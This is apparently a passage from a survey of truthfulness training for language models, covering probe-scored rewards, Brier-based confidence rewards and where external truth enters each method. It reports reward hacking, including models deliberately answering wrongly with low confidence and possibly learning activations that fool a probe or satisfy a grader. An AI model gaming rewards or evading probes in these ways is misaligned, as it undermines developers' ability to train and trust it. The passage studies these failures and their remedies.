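In use, the trained model writes 32 replies to each flagged claim. A vote decides whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and the probe for that action picks the best reply. That reply goes into the text before the model continues.

The whole procedure reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 of these percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from the effect of inserted corrections on the text that followed, and 13 from retracting or correcting the flagged claims themselves. Without inserted corrections, the reduction was 31%, and the untrained model achieved a similar reduction when it used the monitor and inserted its own corrections.

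The 10-point gain is still evidence that training on a probe's score can improve a model's ordinary writing. The model made about as many claims per answer after training (63.4) as before (63.6), so the gain didn't come from saying less. Its score on the MMLU exam fell slightly, from 69.2% to 67.2%.

The model was better at retracting false claims than at correcting them. The monitor caught 56% of the trained model's false claims. Of those, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and handled the rest badly, so it corrected only about 12% of all its false claims. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar gap between doubting an answer and having a better one.

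Prasad and colleagues also compared the probes with the model's own stated judgement. The untrained Gemma wrote 256 replies to each flagged claim, and the researchers chose among them using either the probes or Gemma's grades from 1 to 10. The probe-based choices succeeded almost 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations therefore contained information about the quality of the replies that its grades didn't reflect. But the probes, unlike Gemma, had been trained on labelled examples of this exact task. A scale of ten whole numbers also produces many ties among 256 replies, so P(True) might have done better than the grades.

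Training a model against a probe can teach it to produce activations that mislead the probe. Reading activations from a frozen copy of the model makes this harder, because the trained model can then change the probe's score only by changing its text. Using the probe to choose replies worked equally well with activations from the original and the trained model, so there was no sign of evasion after 360 training steps, though more training might change that. The final evaluation also relied on Gemini, so a model that had learned to satisfy Gemini's particular judgements would have looked more accurate than it was. Prasad and colleagues checked some of the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

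Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 steps. They estimate that the grader the probes imitate, Gemini with web search, would have cost about $344,000.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

A developer can also reward a model for stating how likely its answer is to be right. The model gives an answer and a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, and a checker decides whether the answer is correct. The negative Brier score pays $-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when $c = p$, and it then equals

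$$-p(1-p).$$

This reward encourages honest confidence, but it has a serious flaw because a model can raise its score by answering wrongly. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of at most −0.24. If it instead gives an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as a colour when the question asks for a city, and states a confidence near zero, it gets almost the maximum of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

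One way to prevent it, which Damani and colleagues had already proposed, is to add a point for a right answer. The best expected reward becomes

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2,$$

which always rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating an honest confidence. The balance between the two parts matters. If the Brier penalty counts double, the best expected reward is $2p^2 - p$, which is negative whenever $p$ is between 0 and 0.5. A model with a 40% chance of being right would then do better by answering wrongly on purpose.

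Tan and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding such incentives. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. No model can gain by being less accurate or by misstating its confidence if

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0 \quad \text{for every } c,$$

and if a right answer with almost no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one. For the Brier reward with the extra point, both fractions equal −2. Rewarding only correctness also passes, since both fractions are zero, but it gives the model no reason to state an honest confidence.

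The condition is closely related to Kalai and colleagues' penalty for wrong answers, which equals $t/(1-t)$ points for a confidence threshold of $t$. Suppose a model answers whenever its stated confidence $c$ exceeds the threshold. Averaging over all thresholds with weight $2(1-t)$ gives

$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad -\int_0^c 2t\,dt = -c^2$$

for right and wrong answers. This is exactly the Brier reward with the extra point.

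Tan and colleagues trained models on maths problems and on questions about supplied texts. They found that models could learn to answer some questions wrongly with low confidence when the rewards failed their condition. Models trained with rewards that met the condition were less prone to this.

When a model doesn't know the answer, this kind of reward encourages it to state low confidence, the opposite of what rewarding a high self-rating does. With a 10% chance of being right, stating 10% confidence earns 0.01 on average, while stating 90% earns −0.63. A false belief also lowers the reward, because the checker marks the answer wrong however plausible the model finds it. However, this method requires a known correct answer to every training question.

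### Where outside truth enters

The methods differ most in where they use information about truth from outside the model:

| Training method | What earns the reward | Where outside truth enters the training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, original rater | High P(True) | Nowhere |
| Zhang and colleagues, trained rater | High P(True) | Checked answers to other questions train the rater |
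| Zhao and colleagues | High self-certainty | Nowhere |
| Lu and colleagues | Higher certainty in most comparisons | Nowhere |
| He and colleagues, majority vote | Agreement among samples | Nowhere |
| He and colleagues, self-verification | The model's own verdict | The rules of arithmetic make the answer checkable |
| Ma and colleagues | Self-certainty and imitation | Verified reasoning for some questions |
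| Prasad and colleagues | A high probe score | Web-checked claims and graded replies train the probes |
| Tan and colleagues | Correctness and honest confidence | A checker marks every training answer |

A developer using these methods still needs held-out problems with known answers to decide when to stop training, because the reward can keep rising as accuracy falls.

A rater or probe needs external truth labels only for its own training, and can then score any number of new answers. But it can misjudge those answers, and optimization tends to find wrong answers that it scores highly. A reliable checker that marks every answer avoids this problem on the training questions.

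Self-certainty may still help a model learn from true answers later. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B for one pass on self-certainty and then one pass on true answers, and it scored 67.2% on the maths test, compared with 64.4% after two passes on true answers. Mixing the two signals equally in a single pass gave 63.2%, slightly below the 63.6% from true answers alone. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the self-certainty pass makes the model's reasoning more coherent, so that rewards for true answers can pick out the correct reasoning more easily.
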